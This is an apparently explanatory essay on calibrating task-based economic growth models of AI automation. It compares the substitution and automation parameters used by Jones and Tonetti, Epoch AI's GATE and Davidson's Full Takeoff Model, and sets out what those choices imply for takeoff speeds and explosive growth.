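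Copying 81 per cent into GATE would imply that AI can already do four fifths of the labour tasks in the world economy, but that value is outside GATE's permitted range. The opposite mistake, using a β of 10 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's model, is harder to notice. It would imply that people still do nine tenths of the tasks of 1950, which would be hard to reconcile with the 42 per cent of income that goes to capital.

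The two values also differ in whether a task must be done by a machine to count as automated. GATE's β depends on what AI can do, and a planner then decides how much computing power to give each task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task counts as automated only when the machine is cheaper than the worker.

The same care applies to speeds. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-content figure of 10 per cent and Jones and Tonetti's x cover roughly the same thirty years, but by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines took over about two fifths of the tasks that people still did in 1987. A large gap is to be expected, because the task-content figure is net of new tasks and x excludes them by design. The two also weight tasks differently. A speed of automation taken from the task-content figure would be much slower than one taken from Jones and Tonetti.

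### What happens when x is halved

The automation rate matters to Jones and Tonetti because their main historical finding depends on it. As displaced workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, labour looks more productive in the aggregate figures. In the simplest case, where people are equally productive at all tasks,

growth of A_L = growth of general technology + people's improvement at their own tasks + x/(1 − σ)

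In private business A_L grew by 2.3 per cent a year. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, the last term is about 2.4, which leaves −0.1 points for general technology and for people getting better at their work. Total productivity, the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, rose by 1.2 per cent a year, so better machines must have provided the remaining 1.3 points. Because machines account for 35 per cent of income, they must have improved about 3.7 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti get 3.6 from unrounded data.

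They then tested what would happen if the language model had reported twice the true x. The last term in the equation falls to 1.2, which leaves 1.1 points for general technology and people. That accounts for nearly all of the growth in total productivity. The advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year. It drops below 3 points in all six sectors the paper covers, and to −1.0 in software.

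These figures are lower bounds. They assume that newly automated tasks used as much labour as the average human task, but Jones and Tonetti argue that these tasks probably used more, because machines tend to be good at what people find hard. If x is halved, the accounts alone are no longer enough to establish that machines improved faster than people, though machines may still have done so.

Halving x also lowers the advantage more than any change to σ could. The elasticity σ affects the calculation mainly through x/(1 − σ), which can't fall below x even if σ is zero. In the January slides, which used a σ of 0.5, halving x lowered the advantage from about 6 points to 1.2. The slides report the same 1.2 for the original x with a σ of zero, because x/(1 − σ) equals 1.7 in both cases.

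A halved x would be a large error, though. Starting from 33 per cent in 1950, it would mean that machines did about 64 per cent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81. I would not rule out that the language model's figure is 17 points too high. That depends mostly on how it classified jobs such as driving a tractor, where a machine does the work and a person is still present. Historians could settle this by labelling a random sample of the same tasks under a stricter definition.

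### Inferring the series from industry accounts

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, avoid this problem by not labelling tasks. (Benjamin Jones also worked on the model of Aghion and colleagues, and is not the Charles Jones who wrote with Tonetti.) They assume that productivity growth has only two sources, more automated tasks and better machines. Both raise output, but they push capital's share of income in opposite directions. This lets them use observed productivity growth and capital's share to solve for the automated share of tasks and the productivity of machines in each year.

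Jones and Tonetti report that in this series the average productivity of machines in manufacturing has hardly grown since 1960. That seems to contradict their finding that machines have improved rapidly. The average may be flat because it covers a growing set of tasks. If machines start out worse at newly automated tasks than at old ones, the average can stay flat even while the machines improve at every task.

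The two methods also assign growth differently. Benjamin Jones and Liu hold people's productivity at each task constant, so their estimates of automation and machine improvement include any gains from better workers or general technological progress. Charles Jones and Tonetti allow for both, which leaves more unknowns than the accounts can identify, so they use the language model to supply the missing one. Caunedo and Keller (2024) instead measure improvement in machines from the falling price of new equipment, assuming that capital is equally productive at all tasks.

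The series from industry accounts has the advantage that anyone can reproduce it from published data, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that nothing else raised productivity. Modellers should not combine β from one method with the machine growth rate from the other, because each method's pair of values reproduces past growth only when used together.

### New tasks and tasks that return to people

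All the series of β so far assume a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. They also tried a version of their model in which new products bring new tasks, but left it out because it was considerably more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. Epoch AI keeps GATE's list fixed for simplicity and names this as a limitation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo think workers have kept a roughly stable share of income through two centuries of automation mainly because new tasks emerged. Farm machinery displaced workers while factories and offices created jobs for clerks, engineers and machinists. In earlier work they found about half of the growth in employment between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. They estimate that in the past thirty years the displacement of workers has been stronger, and the creation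 of new tasks for them considerably weaker, than in the decades before.

New tasks could have a large effect on x. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the tasks in today's economy are new since 1950 and that people do all of them. Machines would then do 61 per cent of all tasks instead of 81, and the automation rate net of new tasks would be about 0.7 per cent a year instead of 1.7. This is a larger reduction than in the halving test. Jones and Tonetti would object that the old tasks already include this work. They are probably right about some of it, since a spreadsheet is a new way to keep accounts, but a computer security specialist's work is harder to match to a task that existed in 1950.

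The direction of a forecast's error depends on how many new tasks AI creates for people. If it creates few, the 1.7 per cent figure is closer to the speed a model should use, because that figure excludes new tasks. If it creates as many as earlier machines did, a model with a fixed list of tasks will overstate how quickly human work disappears.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that tasks never return to people once machines have taken them over. They consider this plausible because their data cover periods of a decade or more. In their model, though, people could in principle become cheaper again if wages fell relative to the price of machines. Wages mostly rose relative to machine costs in the period they studied, which would have made such reversals rare. A scenario in which AI lowers wages would make the assumption less plausible. In GATE, the automated share rises with the computing power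 behind the largest AI model, so it does not fall while that computing power grows.

### Where displaced workers go

The effect of automation on output also depends on whether displaced workers find other tasks. GATE can be set to complete reallocation, which is the default, or to none. With no reallocation, each worker is born with skills for a single task, and the number of people trained for each task grows with the population, at a default rate of 0.25 per cent a year. Epoch AI left out intermediate cases because workers would have to choose tasks partly by how soon they expected AI to take them over, which would tie every decision about labour to every decision about investment in AI.

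Whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks matters more as automation proceeds. Suppose the automated share in GATE rises from 10 to 55 per cent, which halves the number of human tasks, and the supply of digital workers is unlimited for every task they can do. With the default ρ, the total of labour tasks rises 5.8 times if displaced workers move and 2.9 times if they do not, because the move doubles the labour on each remaining task.

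Jones and Tonetti's estimates assume complete reallocation throughout, and this assumption is built into the term x/(1 − σ). The term is the sum of x, which comes from workers concentrating on fewer tasks, and xσ/(1 − σ), which comes from having fewer weak links. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, reallocation contributes 1.7 of the 2.4 points a year and the removal of weak links contributes 0.7. A modeller who uses this x for a scenario where displaced workers stay out of work should therefore expect automation to contribute only 0.7 points a year through this channel.

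Complete reallocation is a reasonable assumption for seven decades in which most displaced workers, or their children, eventually found other jobs. It is much less safe for a model in which AI takes over most tasks within a few years. Running GATE with and without this assumption is an easy way to see how much of a forecast depends on workers changing jobs as soon as AI replaces them.

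## Using the values in compute-based takeoff models

Jones and Tonetti estimate the rate of automation from historical data. A compute-based takeoff model instead calculates it from the computing power used to train AI. As AI takes over part of research and production, computing power grows faster, and the next AI systems can automate more. The substitution parameter ρ determines how strong this feedback is while people still do some of the tasks.

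### The Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the switch within a year if they prioritised it. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a professional.

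Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. His best guess is that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) to train with the algorithms of 2020, and that AI at the 20 per cent mark would take 10^32. He calls this ten-thousandfold difference the effective FLOP gap and considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible.

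The Full Takeoff Model takes its economics from task-based models such as that of Aghion and colleagues. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and total factor productivity (a multiplier for general efficiency).

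In each period, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The CES functions then turn capital, people and AI into goods and research. Research makes chips cheaper and algorithms better, and higher output leaves more money for training, so the next training run is larger and AI can do more tasks. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about 5 doublings of computation per dollar. Each doubling of spending on software research brings only about 1.25 doublings of algorithm quality.

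Davidson set the rules for spending by hand. He assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks. The people and equipment in hardware research then grow by about 17 per cent a year instead of 4.

### Where ρ slows the feedback

Suppose AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks and the displaced workers move to the rest. Leaving capital aside, output then rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and at most

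(1/(1 − x))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The minimum applies if AI does only as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one. This gain comes entirely from reallocating people to the remaining tasks, so ρ doesn't affect it. The maximum applies if AI does unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, or a σ of two thirds, which makes the exponent 3. The table compares his maximums with those for GATE's default and for the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

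| Share automated | Minimum | Ceiling, ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling, ρ = −0.65 | Ceiling, ρ = −2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 34 | 7.2 |

The same arithmetic holds for research, with "output" meaning the research done in a year. If AI automates half of software research, output rises between 2 and 8 times at Davidson's ρ, depending on the number of AI workers. If AI does ten times as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one, the factor is 4.6, and if it does a hundred times as much, 6.6. Davidson expects the number of AI workers to be large, because he assumes that soon after investors recognise AI's potential, about 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power will go to running AI for software research.

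If ρ were zero, the CES function would become Zeira's multiplicative form, known as Cobb–Douglas. AI could then speed up research without limit while people still did most of it. Replying to a reader's questions online, Davidson confirmed that takeoff is slower with CES than with Cobb–Douglas because the tasks AI cannot yet perform hold back the rest.

A simplified version of the loop shows how much ρ can affect the time needed to cross the FLOP gap. In this version, developers would cross the gap at a steady speed without automation, the human share of research falls evenly from 100 per cent to zero as they cross, and AI labour is unlimited. Automation then cuts the crossing time to (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) of the original, which is a quarter at Davidson's σ of two thirds, 41 per cent at 0.3, and half at zero.

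Even the lowest possible σ only doubles the length of the crossing compared with Davidson's value, because displaced workers who move to the remaining research tasks speed them up whatever σ is. Raising σ to 0.87, the top of Knoblach and colleagues' range, has a larger effect, cutting the crossing to about 12 per cent of its length at Davidson's value.

Automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 in Davidson's simulations, compared with 4 in this simplified version. The factors differ partly because, in the simulations, spending on training depends on automation only indirectly, through economic growth, and because research has diminishing returns and needs equipment as well as workers.

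### What the values rest on

Davidson calls the evidence he used for ρ "weakly-relevant". The value of −0.5 is compatible with economic estimates of the capital–labour elasticity, because it implies a σ of two thirds, a little above the middle of Knoblach and colleagues' range. The model's public settings also use −0.5 for the cognitive tasks in research.

Davidson reserves a fixed fraction of tasks for machines and equipment. Neither people nor AI can do these tasks, so they still limit output after AI has automated all cognitive work. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would multiply GDP by about 6 and progress in hardware research by about 100. The first part of the full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives a GDP multiple of about 4. In software research, the computing power that researchers need for experiments takes the place of capital. The role of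 this computing power later became a separate dispute.

Those guesses can be converted into values of ρ. If capital receives 35 per cent of spending and cognitive work receives the rest, unlimited cognitive work multiplies output by 0.35^(1/ρ). A ceiling of 4 then implies a ρ of −0.76, a ceiling of 6 implies −0.59, and a ceiling of 100 implies −0.23. The corresponding values of σ are 0.57, 0.63 and 0.81, all within Knoblach and colleagues' range. Economic estimates therefore cannot decide between a ceiling of 4 and one of 100. (Capital's share in hardware research may not be 35 per cent, which would change the last figure somewhat.)

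Davidson chose values that make GDP depend much more on physical infrastructure than research does, and he justified them with a thought experiment. If someone uploaded the smartest minds to computers and ran billions of copies at 100 times human speed, he wrote, research would speed up a lot. The same minds could not raise GDP by nearly as much by providing goods and services with existing technology. The intuition is reasonable, but nobody has observed such a world, and past automation offers little to check it against.

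Davidson's value for substitution between tasks also conflicts with Jones and Tonetti's automation rate. With x at 1.7 per cent and σ at two thirds, their automation term x/(1 − σ) is 5.1 percentage points a year, but measured labour productivity in private business grew by only 2.3 per cent a year, so general technology and people's ability at their own tasks would together have had to get worse by 2.8 per cent a year. A modeller can use either Davidson's ρ or Jones and Tonetti's series for the automated share, but the two make little sense together as an account of the past.

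### Takeoff length and the parameters behind it

Davidson first estimated takeoff without automation. Human investment alone would grow effective compute about threefold each year, so crossing a ten-thousandfold gap would take about 8 years. The full model adds bottlenecks that lengthen the crossing to about 12 years, and automation then shortens it to about 5.

Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations that drew every parameter at random from a range of values. The median takeoff was 2.9 years and the median year for AGI was 2043. In a tenth of the runs that reached AGI before 2100, takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years, and in another tenth it lasted more than 12.5 years. The median was shorter than 5 years partly because he discarded draws in which AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI research, which removed many of the largest gaps. Some of the remaining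 draws also made research easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045. These figures differ between versions of the model, so anyone quoting them should say which version they come from. Davidson's personal estimate, which allows for sudden jumps in AI ability and delays in putting AI to use, was a median of 3 years, with a 10% chance that takeoff would last more than 20 years.

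All these figures are the model's output as of 2023. When Davidson lowered the median computation needed for AGI from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the AGI date moved to 2033. Someone running the model today should reconsider that requirement first, and should also revise the filter on current automation, since it reflects what AI could do in 2023. Epoch AI coded the model and ran its simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website it built, where users can enter their own values.

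Davidson tested each parameter by moving it from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The computation needed for AGI had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the FLOP gap, the penalty for having more researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy. The parameter for how strongly the remaining cognitive tasks hold back research ranked sixth. The equivalent parameters for goods and services and for capital were not among the seven he listed.

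The simplified loop helps explain this ranking. If developers cross the gap at a steady speed, widening it from one order of magnitude to eight makes takeoff eight times as long, while lowering σ from two thirds to zero only doubles takeoff's length. But the ranking also depends on the ranges Davidson chose, and ρ would have ranked higher with a wider range.

The sixth-place ranking also applies only to AI's capabilities, not to GDP, which capital can limit even when AI labour is abundant. In the full report, Davidson says that going from 100 billion to a trillion AGIs might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. Anyone using the model to forecast economic growth should therefore test the capital ceiling as carefully as the FLOP gap.

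### How ρ works in GATE

Davidson considered his fixed investment rules a significant weakness, and mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investors respond to future profits. Epoch AI's *GATE* replaces such rules with a planner who chooses how much to save and how to divide investment between chips, AI research and other capital. The planner maximises the present value of people's consumption, and increasing the stock of chips or other capital too quickly costs extra.

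GATE has three modules. The first calculates how much effective compute investment in AI buys. The second determines how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for them. In the third, human and digital labour combine with capital to produce output, part of which the planner reinvests in AI.

In GATE, ρ (default −0.65, permitted range −5 to −0.2) appears only in the third module. The money for research comes from output, and ρ affects research mainly by changing how much there is to invest and what an investment in AI is worth. The Full Takeoff Model has separate CES functions for research, so ρ directly limits how much AI can speed up hardware and software progress.

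The table below shows how much ρ could matter for output. It assumes that AI labour is unlimited on every automated task, that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and that the capital stock stays fixed. The figures are calculated directly from GATE's production function, with its default labour exponent of 0.65. In a full simulation, the planner would also adjust investment, and capital would grow.

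| ρ | σ | Output multiple, 10% to 50% automated | Growth per year if this takes ten years | Output multiple, 10% to 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 4.7% | 5.6 |
| −2.33 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 5.6% | 7.7 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 10.2% | 38 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 9.9 | 26% | about 5,300 |

The permitted range for ρ therefore includes both fast but recognisable growth and growth far beyond the historical record. The last row overstates what a simulation would produce, though, because it assumes unlimited labour. The number of digital workers hardly matters at the other end of the range, but it matters a great deal when σ is close to 1. If AI has automated half of the tasks and does a hundred times as much work on each of them as people do on each remaining task, the labour total reaches 93 per cent of its ceiling at GATE's default, but only 19 per cent with ρ at −0.2.

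A low ρ should also lead the planner to shift computing power from running AI to training it. When tasks are strong complements, additional digital workers on automated tasks add very little, so the planner gains more by training a larger model that can automate more tasks. With ρ near zero, running more copies of the existing AI is more valuable. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending follows preset rates, so it cannot adjust in this way.

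The two models also differ on what happens after AI has automated every cognitive task. In Davidson's model, the tasks reserved for capital cap GDP at about 6 times its earlier level until the capital stock grows or technology improves. GATE has no such ceiling, because the elasticity between its labour total and capital is 1. With capital unchanged, a thousandfold increase in digital workers would multiply output by about 89, and a sixteenfold increase would exceed Davidson's limit. Users of GATE can add a fixed factor such as land, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the model allows only limited flexibility in how labour, capital and such factors substitute for one another. The treatment of capital probably explains more of the difference between the two models' forecasts than their substitution parameters (−0.5 versus −0.65) do.

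The models also start from different levels of automation. GATE begins with 10 per cent of labour tasks automated, while Davidson discarded any draw in which AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy. He weighted tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, after computers had taken over much clerical work, so neither share can simply replace the other.

### Criticism of the model's parameters

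*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, posted with Davidson's encouragement, gives five arguments for later dates than the model's. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the more basic problem that the model's parameters are abstract and changing one can change what the others mean.

The critic raised the computation needed for AGI from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and left the requirement for automating 20 per cent of tasks at 10^32. Investors in the model then woke up about two and a half years earlier, even though the easy tasks were not supposed to have become easier. The critic traced this to the code, which calculates the requirement at every level of automation from a single formula based on the AGI requirement and the FLOP gap. Widening the gap above 20 per cent therefore also spreads out the requirements below it. By that formula, the computation needed to automate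 5 per cent of tasks fell to about a twelfth of its earlier value.

When the critic rewrote the formula so that the early tasks no longer depended on the gap, the same change did not affect the early milestones and produced a takeoff of 11 years instead of about 8.6. Davidson replied in a comment that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20 per cent, one would expect them to be closer together below it too. That is a fair defence of the formula as a default, but it does not help a user who has a reason to change only one end.

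Another objection is that the causes of a slow takeoff may also make tasks harder to substitute for one another, which would lower ρ. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, because a wider gap lets partly capable AI arrive sooner and help with research. As a counterexample, the critic widened the gap to ten million, lowered ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25 and switched off an option that lets AI make up for less training by thinking longer. AGI then arrived later than under Davidson's settings, even though its difficulty was the same. With half of research automated, the lower ρ alone reduces the maximum boost from 8 times to about 3.5.

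Davidson linked some parameters in his simulations, but the links he describes as most important are among training requirements, the FLOP gap and the growth of investment, and don't include ρ. His sensitivity test changes ρ alone, so it cannot show how much ρ matters when ρ and the FLOP gap change together.

The critic also objected to how Davidson handles new tasks. If AI creates tasks that it cannot do itself, automating all the work of 2020 would not be full automation. Davidson suggested lowering ρ in that case and counting the new tasks when estimating the computation AGI needs. The critic replied that the estimate would then depend on AGI's arrival date, which the model is supposed to predict, because more new tasks would exist by a later date.

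The CES formula supports the critic here, because ρ drops out of it once AI can do every task. New tasks would leave some work to humans, so the limit on output would remain. A modeller who expects many new tasks should change the link between effective compute and the automated share, and choose ρ only to reflect how well tasks substitute for one another.

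## Calibrating a full growth model on seventy years of automation

Davidson and Epoch AI use borrowed parameter values in models where computing power sets the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti also base the pace itself on the past. They fit a task-based model to American data for 1950 to 2023, then run it forward. They call the paper preliminary, and its figures have changed with every draft. Unless otherwise noted, the numbers in this section come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026.

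### Splitting past productivity growth in two

Jones and Tonetti divide the yearly growth of total productivity into two parts:

growth of total productivity = baseline + s_K × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline is the growth that would remain if machines improved at their tasks only as fast as people do at theirs. It combines general technology with people's own improvement. The rest of growth comes from machines improving faster than people. This difference is weighted by capital's share of income, s_K, because it affects only the tasks machines do. For private business, the sum is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about the measured 1.2 per cent a year. Machines' faster improvement therefore accounts for all the growth, if σ is 0.3 and the language model's estimate of the automation rate is right.

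In this formula, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to growth at the moment of the switch. A firm switches when the cost of the machine falls to the cost of the worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes in later years, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth new firms cause, where the answer depends on how long companies like Apple or Google count as new. Automation contributed nothing to growth if it means only the switch, but most of growth if it includes the later improvement. A summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026 puts the figure at "around half".

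The zero holds only if machines gradually become cheaper than workers. If a machine arrives that does a task at a tenth of the worker's cost, firms gain at once, and the formula leaves out that gain. Gradual change describes seven decades of farm machinery fairly well, but it may fit less well when one software release can take over many tasks.

The baseline of −0.1 looks surprisingly low, since it implies that people have hardly got better at anything. Jones and Tonetti point out that the official statistics already remove the effect of longer schooling. They also ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. This comparison is persuasive for essays but less so for surgery, where techniques have improved along with the instruments.

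The baseline could be large in some industries. It could account for up to 9.0 percentage points of the computer industry's 12.8 per cent annual productivity growth, and up to 1.5 points of farming's 3.3 per cent. It is at most zero in software and at most −0.5 points in car making.

### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure what automation contributed over the whole period, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the historical rate, but only on the one-third of tasks they already did. Because tasks are complements, the share of income going to those tasks, s_K, would have shrunk, so better machines would have brought less benefit.

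The arithmetic is short for a single industry. Automation at rate x raises the ratio of capital's income to workers' income by at least x/s_K a year. In car making x was 2.4 per cent and capital's average share 43 per cent, so automation raised the ratio by about 5.6 per cent a year, which is more than fivefold between 1987 and 2017. Capital ended the period with 52 per cent of the industry's income, a ratio of 1.1. Without the automation the ratio would have been about 0.2 and capital's share about 17 per cent. (Jones and Tonetti get 16.)

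For private business they also let wages and the rental price of capital respond. Capital's share in 2023 is then practically zero instead of the actual 42 per cent, and at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since 1950 disappears. The loss is smaller in the industries where they freeze automation in 1987: 57 per cent in car making, 50 per cent in retail and software, and 20 per cent in computers. A later freeze leaves less time for the effect to build up. Farming loses only 28 per cent even with a freeze in 1950, because capital receives two thirds of its income and machines had the smallest advantage there.

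The result for private business depends on σ:

| σ | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' advantage over people, at least | Productivity growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 points a year | 2.2 points a year | 57% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |

Past automation looks more important in the table when σ is high, because a given rate of automation then explains more of the growth in labour's productivity, through the term x/(1 − σ). This may be surprising, since a low σ makes weak links more restrictive. A loss of 134 per cent means that productivity would have fallen by about 0.4 per cent a year in the frozen economy, which is hard to believe. This suggests that a σ of 0.5 and an automation rate of 1.7 per cent are not both right. If Young's estimate of about a half is close to the true task elasticity, the language model has probably overstated how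 fast firms automated. An x of about 1.15 per cent would bring the baseline up to zero.

Jones and Tonetti do not report the loss for an x half as large, but their formula gives a rough answer. With x halved, the machines' advantage in private business is only 0.1 points a year, so the lower bound on the loss is at most 3 or 4 per cent of productivity growth. The true loss could be much larger, but the claim that automation drove most past growth depends on the language model being roughly right.

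The frozen economy is also a thought experiment, not a forecast of what a ban on automation would have done. It assumes machines and people would have improved at their historical rates. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort presumably shifts when firms can automate a task. Engineers who could not sell machines for new tasks might instead have worked on better tools for people, which would have made the loss smaller.

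### How automation and ideas feed each other

The accounting takes the improvement of machines as given. To say anything about the future, Jones and Tonetti have to explain it, and they do so with a stock of ideas, Q, that grows according to

yearly increase in Q = q × R^λ × Q^ϕ

where R is research spending and q is a constant. Following a study by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb from 2020, they set λ to 1 and ϕ to −2. With these values, ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. Once the stock has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same percentage rate. If research spending grows by 3 per cent a year, ideas grow by 1 per cent.

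In each simulated year, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to the stock of ideas. New ideas make machines better at every task they can do, and make people slightly better too. Machines become cheaper than workers at the next-hardest task, so firms automate it, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this cycle a flywheel.

Research in this model uses the same mix of goods as everything else the economy produces, so automating goods production automates research to the same extent, with the same σ. Davidson's model is more detailed here because it treats research separately.

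The model also needs a curve for how good machines are, relative to people, at each task from the easiest to the hardest. Jones and Tonetti choose its shape so that the model matches the automated share and capital's share of income in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. These data pin down the part of the curve that firms have already passed, but not its shape among the last few tasks, so the paper runs three versions. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, about 3 per cent of tasks always need people. In the baseline, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

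The accounts give only the combined contribution of people's improvement and general technology, which was −0.1 points a year. Jones and Tonetti divide this into +0.5 for people, which they chose "via introspection" rather than from the data or the literature, and −0.6 for general technology, which they let fade slowly to zero. The fade can eventually add 0.6 points to growth whatever happens to automation, and they do not report how much of the acceleration in their simulations comes from it.

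### Two calibrations

The paper's simulations start in 2020 and use two values for how fast machines improve. One matches private business as a whole, for the case where AI continues historical patterns. The other matches the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, for the case where AI breaks with the past.

| | AI as in private business | AI as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
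| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Improvement in machines from 1% more ideas | 4.13% | 9.96% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Income per person in 2040, relative to the old trend | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| Income per person in 2060, relative to the old trend | 1.13 times | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

In the private business calibration, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Whether machines will eventually do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, because the economy is still far from automating the last ones. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, it ends up at 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.

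Tasks that people must always do also limit the level of output. If these were 5 per cent of all tasks and machines became infinitely good at the rest, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is only about 3.6 when σ is 0.3.

In the computer calibration, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No economy could reach infinite income, so that date is better read as when the model stops being usable.

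The year of the explosion deserves little weight, because the computer calibration already has growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, while American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti say that automating the weak links away takes about 40 years, which is more informative than the date. If machines throughout the economy began to improve at this pace in 2030, the explosion would come around 2070.

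The simulation also only partly copies the computer industry's growth. Productivity in that industry grew by 12.8 per cent a year, and most of this could have come from the baseline term. The simulation uses the industry's gap between machines' and people's improvement but keeps people's improvement at 0.5 per cent. An economy that fully copied the industry would take off much faster.

The results have changed considerably between drafts. Version 0.3, from January 2026, had a single calibration, in which machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people and output was 19 per cent above trend by 2060. Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate the key weak link in their results. By March the machines' advantage was 3 points and the output gain in 2060 was 13 per cent. In a talk on 1 May, Jones showed newer runs with a gain of 15 per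 cent in 2060 if AI continues past trends. The computer calibration, by then called "Moore's Law Everywhere", had growth of 13 per cent in 2040, up from 9.6 per cent in March.

The elasticity may also have changed between drafts. The March version uses a σ of 0.3, but Bayesian Investor's post on the "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario quotes 0.2. Through all these changes, the conclusion has remained that growth accelerates slowly if AI resembles past automation. The size of the effect under the faster calibration has varied, so a modeller who cites a growth rate from it should name the draft.

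### When growth explodes

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the flywheel in one number, Φ, which they call the degree of dynamic increasing returns. It measures how much growth the economy gets back, through new ideas and automation, for each point of growth it puts in. For the baseline version of the model, in which human tasks shrink towards zero, the exact formula is

Φ = (λ/(1 − ϕ)) × (θ_ℓ + θ_k × s/(1 − s))

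Here θ_k and θ_ℓ are the percentages by which machines and people improve when ideas grow by 1 per cent, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36 per cent. Φ is (1/3) × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57), or 0.95, in the private business calibration and 2.06 in the computer calibration.

If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 per cent, that is 19 per cent a year. If Φ is above 1, the formula has no positive solution and growth explodes. Φ determines whether growth explodes only in the baseline version. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes whatever the value of Φ, and if some tasks always need people, it cannot explode.

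Anyone who rebuilds the model should check the printed value of μ, which helps set the shape of the curve across tasks. The paper gives μ as 3.46 and a related parameter as 3.93, but it probably swapped the two. The long-run capital share is 1/(μ(1 − σ)). If μ is 3.46, the share is 41 per cent and Φ is 1.13, so growth would explode. If μ is 3.93, the share is 36 per cent and Φ is 0.95, as the paper reports. Using the values as printed would therefore reverse the long-run result for private business.

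Φ also has an approximate form that uses only measurable quantities:

Φ ≈ (ψ_ℓ + x/(1 − σ)) / g

In this formula ψ_ℓ is people's yearly improvement at their tasks, x is the initial automation rate and g is the initial growth of total output. When output grows by 3 per cent, research spending also grows by 3 per cent. This produces new ideas, which make people better at their tasks and automate more tasks. If these two effects together raise labour's productivity by more than 3 per cent a year, each round of growth is larger than the one before.

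With ψ_ℓ at 0.5 per cent, x at 1.7, σ at 0.3 and g at 3, Φ is about 1. With x at 4 per cent, as in the computer calibration, it is about 2. If only σ changes, Φ is about 0.8 at a σ of 0.1 and about 1.3 at 0.5. These last two figures are arithmetic with the other inputs held fixed, not simulations by Jones and Tonetti, who would have to refit the whole model for each σ. Refitting could change the results a lot. Bayesian Investor pairs a σ of 0.2 with growth of 13 per cent in 2040, while the March draft has a higher σ and slower growth, so other settings must have changed too.

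Even so, the private business calibration is close to the threshold. Φ reaches 1 if σ is 0.32, or if σ stays at 0.3 and x is 1.75 instead of 1.7 per cent, and nobody can measure either parameter that precisely. Long-run growth rates near the threshold mean little. The approximate formula gives a Φ of 0.98 before rounding, which implies long-run growth of 41 per cent a year instead of the 19 per cent that follows from 0.95.

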